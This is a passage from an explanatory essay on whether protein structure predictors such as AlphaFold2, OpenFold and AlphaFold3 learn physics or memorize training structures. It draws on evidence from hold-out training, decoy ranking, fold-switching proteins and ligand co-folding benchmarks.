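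The hold-outs show that this architecture can predict folds missing from its training data fairly well. They don't rule out that a network trained on the full PDB also stores many complete structures and uses them when it recognizes a protein, and they don't test whether it can find a second shape for a protein in its training data. Bryant and Noé retrained AlphaFold2 with alternative conformations removed, and *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports that their results were mixed.

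*CATH v4.4* describes how researchers split AlphaFold2's 214 million published predictions into domains and flagged those that matched no fold in the CATH catalog as potentially new. This shows that the network isn't limited to copying familiar folds, but experiments are still needed to show whether the new shapes are right.

### Whether the PDB limits larger models

The accuracy of large language models improves fairly predictably with model size, computing power and the amount of data, as long as none of the three holds back the others. Ahdritz and colleagues apply this to their own results. Because cutting the training data did so little harm, they suggest that the PDB's size and diversity hardly constrain AlphaFold2 and that larger versions might therefore do better, though they did not train one.

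The flat top of the curve supports the first half of this claim for a network of AlphaFold2's size, at least early in training. It is weaker evidence about a network ten times larger, which might need more examples. Also, most of the released OpenFold model's training samples were predicted structures, not structures from the PDB.

Later projects have used larger networks and more data. *SeedFold* (2025), from ByteDance, starts from a network similar to AlphaFold3 and increases the number of values stored for each pair of residues from 128 to 512, which roughly doubles the parameters to 923 million. Accuracy improved, and most of the gain came from the first doubling of that number. Making the network deeper helped much less. These results agree with the suggestion that AlphaFold-style models had room to grow.

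But the ByteDance team also expanded the training set to 26.5 million structures, 147 times the number of experimental ones. They did this because AlphaFold3 replaced AlphaFold2's structure module, which has geometric rules built in, with a general-purpose transformer that has to learn such rules from examples. OpenFold's ability to learn from small datasets may therefore depend on AlphaFold2's design and not carry over to its successors. Nearly all the extra structures were AlphaFold2 predictions, so they add examples but no new experimental measurements.

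*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) went further and removed both the triangle updates and the pair grid. Its largest network has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 million predicted structures plus the PDB. A version with 100 million parameters, trained on about 2 million structures, recovers roughly 90% of the largest network's performance, so the larger size brings a modest gain. SimpleFold takes no alignment as input, but it uses a language model trained on a huge number of protein sequences, which can supply some of the same evolutionary information.

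Sequence data may be the more important resource. The research organization Biohub (2026) trained a language model called ESMC on about 2.8 billion protein sequences and built a structure predictor, ESMFold2, on top of it. But ESMFold2 performs best on Biohub's two benchmarks when it also receives alignments.

MarinFold could eventually provide a sharper test of how much a model can learn from structures alone. In *Meet our team*, Bushwick (2026) interviews Tim O'Donnell, a co-author of the OpenFold paper who now works on MarinFold at Open Athena and wants to know how much of what AlphaFold does an ordinary language-model architecture can learn. The *MarinFold* code turns each structure into a string of tokens listing its sequence, contacts and distances, and trains a network on those strings from scratch. The network then predicts distances from a single sequence without an alignment, so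 if it did well on folds held out of training, coevolution in the input could not be the reason. Open Athena describes the work as an ongoing experiment with no models that anyone should use yet, and it has not reported how accuracy depends on the number or variety of structures.

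## Whether the model learns physics or memorizes

The hold-out experiments show that the network can predict folds it never trained on. They don't show how it handles proteins it has already seen, or whether it has picked up any physics. The argument over "physics or memorization" mixes at least four claims, which call for different evidence:

| Claim | What the network would be doing | What would support it |
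|---|---|---|
| Recall | Recognizing a protein and reproducing a structure from training | It keeps predicting a known shape even when another is correct |
| Recombination | Assembling familiar local pieces, guided by the MSA | It predicts new folds made of common parts |
| Learned energy function | Telling plausible structures from implausible ones without an MSA | It ranks candidate structures correctly from a single sequence |
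| Folding simulation | Reproducing the steps by which a real chain folds | Its intermediate structures match experiments |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A network could recall one protein, build another from familiar parts, and use a learned energy function to choose between candidates in both cases.

### What AlQuraishi has said

AlQuraishi applied the recombination claim to the whole field in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a blog post from December 2020. He wrote that essentially all structure prediction had become "some version of local structural homology", because experimenters had probably already seen, at least roughly, every fragment shape that proteins use. He also guessed that AlphaFold2 repairs bad structures in "likely non-physical ways", referring to the repair process and not the finished structures. He called the way real proteins fold "a completely different problem",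 which might take five years or a hundred to solve. DeepMind had released few details at that point, and he warned that he might be projecting from his own work.

By July 2021 AlQuraishi had reviewed DeepMind's paper. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* he suggested that the network works differently depending on the depth of the alignment. With a deep MSA, it may infer the structure within a layer or so, almost entirely from coevolution. With a shallow one, the later layers have to work out the structure, and he suspected that the network then applies "general physics knowledge about protein structure".

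AlQuraishi's main evidence was a DeepMind experiment that removed both recycling and the structure module's geometric attention, which compares residues' positions in space. Accuracy fell substantially for proteins with shallow MSAs. This shows that the network needs more refinement when it has less coevolutionary information. But that refinement could draw on familiar local shapes as easily as on physics, and he labeled his account speculative.

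In the 2024 OpenFold paper, on which AlQuraishi is senior author, Ahdritz and colleagues write that AlphaFold2 in general learns "MSA–structure, not sequence–structure, relationships". They also refer to an "implicit biophysical energy function" that the fully trained network acquires. The two statements are compatible if the network normally relies on the alignment but can also judge a structure without one.

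In June 2024, AlQuraishi spoke to Quanta Magazine about what the models can do. In Saplakoglu's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024), he says that "if you poke AlphaFold in the right way" it produces alternate conformations, which he found encouraging. He also says that the "core problem has been solved", meaning structure prediction.

### Ranking decoys

The idea of a learned energy function comes largely from James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov's *State-of-the-art estimation of protein model accuracy using AlphaFold* (2022). They gave AlphaFold2 a protein's sequence without any related sequences and supplied one decoy at a time as a template. Decoys are computer-made models of the protein, some nearly right and others badly wrong. Without coevolutionary information, the network could succeed only by evaluating how well the sequence fit the decoy's shape.

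AlphaFold2's confidence ranked the decoys about as well as the best existing methods, or better. Roney and Ovchinnikov proposed that AlphaFold2 uses coevolution to search for an approximate shape and a learned energy function to refine it. Nobody had specifically trained the network to learn an energy potential, according to a commentary from the American Physical Society.

"Energy" is a loose term here. The network learns pLDDT by estimating how closely its predictions match structures in the training data, most of which are crystal structures or earlier predictions. A good match to a crystal structure usually means low energy, but not always. AlQuraishi similarly wrote in 2020 that it was more accurate to think of AlphaFold2 as predicting crystal structures than lowest-energy states.

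Ahdritz and colleagues repeated the decoy test on snapshots from OpenFold's training, using 28 proteins chosen at random from the same decoy collection. For each protein, they ranked the decoys by pLDDT and by TM-score, a measure of overall similarity to the true structure, and compared the two rankings. The agreement between them improved slowly, long after the network had become good at ordinary prediction.

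If this result is right, the network doesn't need much of an energy function to predict most proteins well from an MSA. The networks trained on reduced data would also have stopped training too early to learn such a function, so their success on unfamiliar folds would not be evidence of learned physics.

However, the template bug could have distorted the repeated test. If the team followed the original method, the decoys entered as templates, which the network received less often than intended for most of its training. The slow improvement might partly reflect slow learning about templates, and the bug could also have lowered the final score. Running the same test on snapshots from a long run with the corrected code would settle this. The bug doesn't affect Roney and Ovchinnikov's result, which used DeepMind's weights.

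Recall could also help with decoy ranking, because a network trained on a protein's true structure may recognize decoys that resemble it. Designed proteins are useful evidence here because they have no evolutionary history. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), Carlos Outeiral, the lead author of the folding-pathway study, writes that using AlphaFold to screen designs raised their success rate roughly tenfold. He attributes this to a learned energy function, which works well because designers choose idealized folds that are easy to find. He also cites an analysis of protein-design competitions in which similarity to structures already in the PDB was the best predictor of a binder's success, so familiarity may matter too.

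### Folding speeds

The intermediate structures that AlphaFold2 produces during a prediction are a poor guide to how proteins fold. Besides the comparisons with folding type and experimental intermediates, Outeiral and colleagues tested whether proteins that come together early in the prediction also fold quickly in reality, using 79 proteins that fold in two states. For AlphaFold2 the correlation was −0.23, which is in the expected direction but weak, and the team could not claim that it was statistically significant.

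They also looked for clashes, or overlapping atoms, in the intermediate structures. Nearly 30–40% of the intermediate structures from even the best programs, including AlphaFold2, had more clashes than 99% of good experimental structures.

This is evidence against folding simulation but not much evidence against a learned energy function, because programs with an explicit energy function also failed. Rosetta builds structures by swapping in fragments and scoring the result with an energy function. The team measured how often each program would rank a randomly chosen two-state protein above one that folds through intermediates. Rosetta did so 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 74% for using chain length alone. EVfold, which the team considered perhaps the most physically realistic program, reached 66%. An energy function evidently doesn't guarantee a realistic pathway. Outeiral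 and colleagues acknowledge that the predictors may model energies accurately near the final structure.

### Proteins with two folds

A fold-switching protein takes two distinct shapes with the same or nearly the same sequence. A network that had learned the energetics should predict both, while one that relied on memorization might keep predicting whichever shape it had learned best.

Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested this on 92 such proteins. Both shapes of every one were in OpenFold's training set, and probably in AlphaFold2's. The team generated more than 280,000 structures and counted a success when a method produced both shapes:

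| Method | Successes out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold2, standard settings | 11 |
| AlphaFold2, version for complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold3 | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF, which masks parts of the MSA | 7 |
| AF-cluster, which splits the MSA into groups | 18 |
| All methods combined | 32 |

Binding partners often trigger the switch, so the team supplied them where it could. This produced only nine distinct successes, and AlphaFold2 had also achieved seven of them with single chains.

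The network probably trained on both shapes of all 92 proteins but still missed one of the two shapes for 60 of them, so the results don't fit perfect recall. They fit better with a network that stores one dominant shape for each protein.

The team then tried seven fold switchers from outside the training data and found both shapes for only one of them, despite generating about 280,000 more structures. Seven proteins are too few to show that the success rate is lower than the earlier 32 out of 92. If the true rate were still 35%, the team would find both shapes for at most one of the seven about 24% of the time. The stronger evidence for memorization is the team's finding that AlphaFold2 sometimes follows a structure from training over the coevolutionary information in its input.

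The confidence scores also count against the energy claim. About 30% of AF-cluster's structures matched neither experimental shape, but among its highest-ranked structures the share was nearly 70%. When the team compared the two experimental shapes of each protein, AlphaFold2 ranked the lower-energy one higher only half the time, no better than chance.

That comparison is much harder than ranking decoys. At equilibrium, the ratio of the populations of shapes A and B depends on their difference in free energy:

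$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{-(G_A-G_B)/RT},$$

where $R$ is the gas constant and $T$ the temperature. At room temperature, a protein that spends 90% of its time in one shape and 10% in the other has a difference of only about 1.3 kilocalories per mole, roughly the strength of a weak hydrogen bond. An energy function could be good enough to reject a badly folded decoy and still be far too crude to detect this. The fold-switching results therefore argue against an accurate learned energy function, but not against a rough one.

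Bryant and Noé's retrained network, CFold, is a clearer test of memorization because its training data excluded the alternative conformations it was tested on. It predicted more than half of them with high accuracy, so a network can predict many changes of shape without having memorized the exact structure.

### The case for splitting the alignment

AF-cluster is based on the idea that the missing shapes are often due to the input. An MSA can contain relatives that favor different folds, and the more common signal may mask the other. AF-cluster groups similar sequences and runs AlphaFold2 on each group separately, which can reveal the weaker signal.

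Wayment-Steele, Ovchinnikov and colleagues supported this with new experiments in *Prediction of multiple conformational states by combining sequence clustering with AlphaFold2* (2024). They studied KaiB, a fold-switching protein in the bacterial body clock. AF-cluster predicted that one natural variant would prefer the opposite fold from the best-known version, and nuclear magnetic resonance measurements confirmed it. The team also designed three mutations that successfully flipped another KaiB into its second fold. Memorizing KaiB's two known structures could explain why AF-cluster predicts both, but it doesn't easily explain how the method could predict which fold each variant prefers.

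Chakravarty and colleagues reply that the approach doesn't generalize. An earlier analysis had found coevolutionary signals for both folds in 56 of their 92 proteins, yet all the AlphaFold2 methods together succeeded on only 21 of those, or 38%. The overall total implies that they succeeded on at most 11 of the other 36, or 31%. If success depended on the second signal, the gap between these rates should be larger, although the analysis may have missed weak signals in some of the 36. Splitting the alignment seems to reveal real information in some families, while in others AlphaFold2 either doesn't use that information or relies on training structures.

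### Molecules with no relatives to align

Drug binding tests the OpenFold team's caveat about molecules without coevolution. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold3 have to predict a drug molecule's position even though the drug has no evolutionary relatives. The binding site can still leave traces in the protein's MSA.

Škrinjar and colleagues tested four of these models in *Have Protein-Ligand Co-Folding Methods Moved Beyond Memorisation?* (2025). Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 complexes released after the models' training cutoff, sorted by similarity to complexes in the training data. Accuracy fell as similarity decreased, and the team concluded that the models largely memorize how molecules bind. Unfamiliar complexes may also be harder for other reasons, so the trend alone doesn't prove memorization.

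In another experiment, which Outeiral describes in his essay, researchers altered CDK2, a human enzyme that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. They replaced every residue in the binding pocket with glycine, which has no side chain. This removed the groups that hold ATP's phosphates in place. AlphaFold3 and three other models still put ATP where it had been. When the researchers filled the pocket with bulky phenylalanine instead, the models kept ATP there even though its atoms collided with the protein.

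The rest of the sequence still identifies the protein as a kinase, and kinases bind ATP. The models seem to have weighted this association more heavily than the atoms in the pocket. This is the most direct evidence for recall, or at least for a strong association learned from related proteins. It also shows that whatever energy function these models have does not always rule out physically impossible answers.

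AlQuraishi's group and its partners are building OpenFold3, an open counterpart to AlphaFold3. The OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* includes results on the Runs N' Poses benchmark, where AlphaFold3 is still the most accurate overall. Its lead over OpenFold3 is smaller when the team selects each model's best sample by comparing samples with the experimental structure than when it selects by the model's confidence scores. OpenFold3 can therefore generate good structures that its confidence scores don't rank first, so it has a weakness in scoring as well as in search.

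Antibodies also bind their targets without a useful coevolutionary signal, yet Outeiral reports that AlphaFold3's confidence separated successful antibody designs from failures well, with a score of 0.86 where guessing gives 0.5. He thinks the model's learned energy function is good enough when only a few loops of the protein can vary. He now thinks the models have mostly learned "protein genealogy" but know some physics, which is a milder claim than the title of his 2022 paper.

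Newer models may depend less on having seen similar examples in training. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-discovery sister company, reports that its IsoDDE system roughly doubles AlphaFold3's accuracy on the complexes least like the training data. The company has published too little for outsiders to tell whether the improvement comes from a better model or from private data that includes similar complexes.
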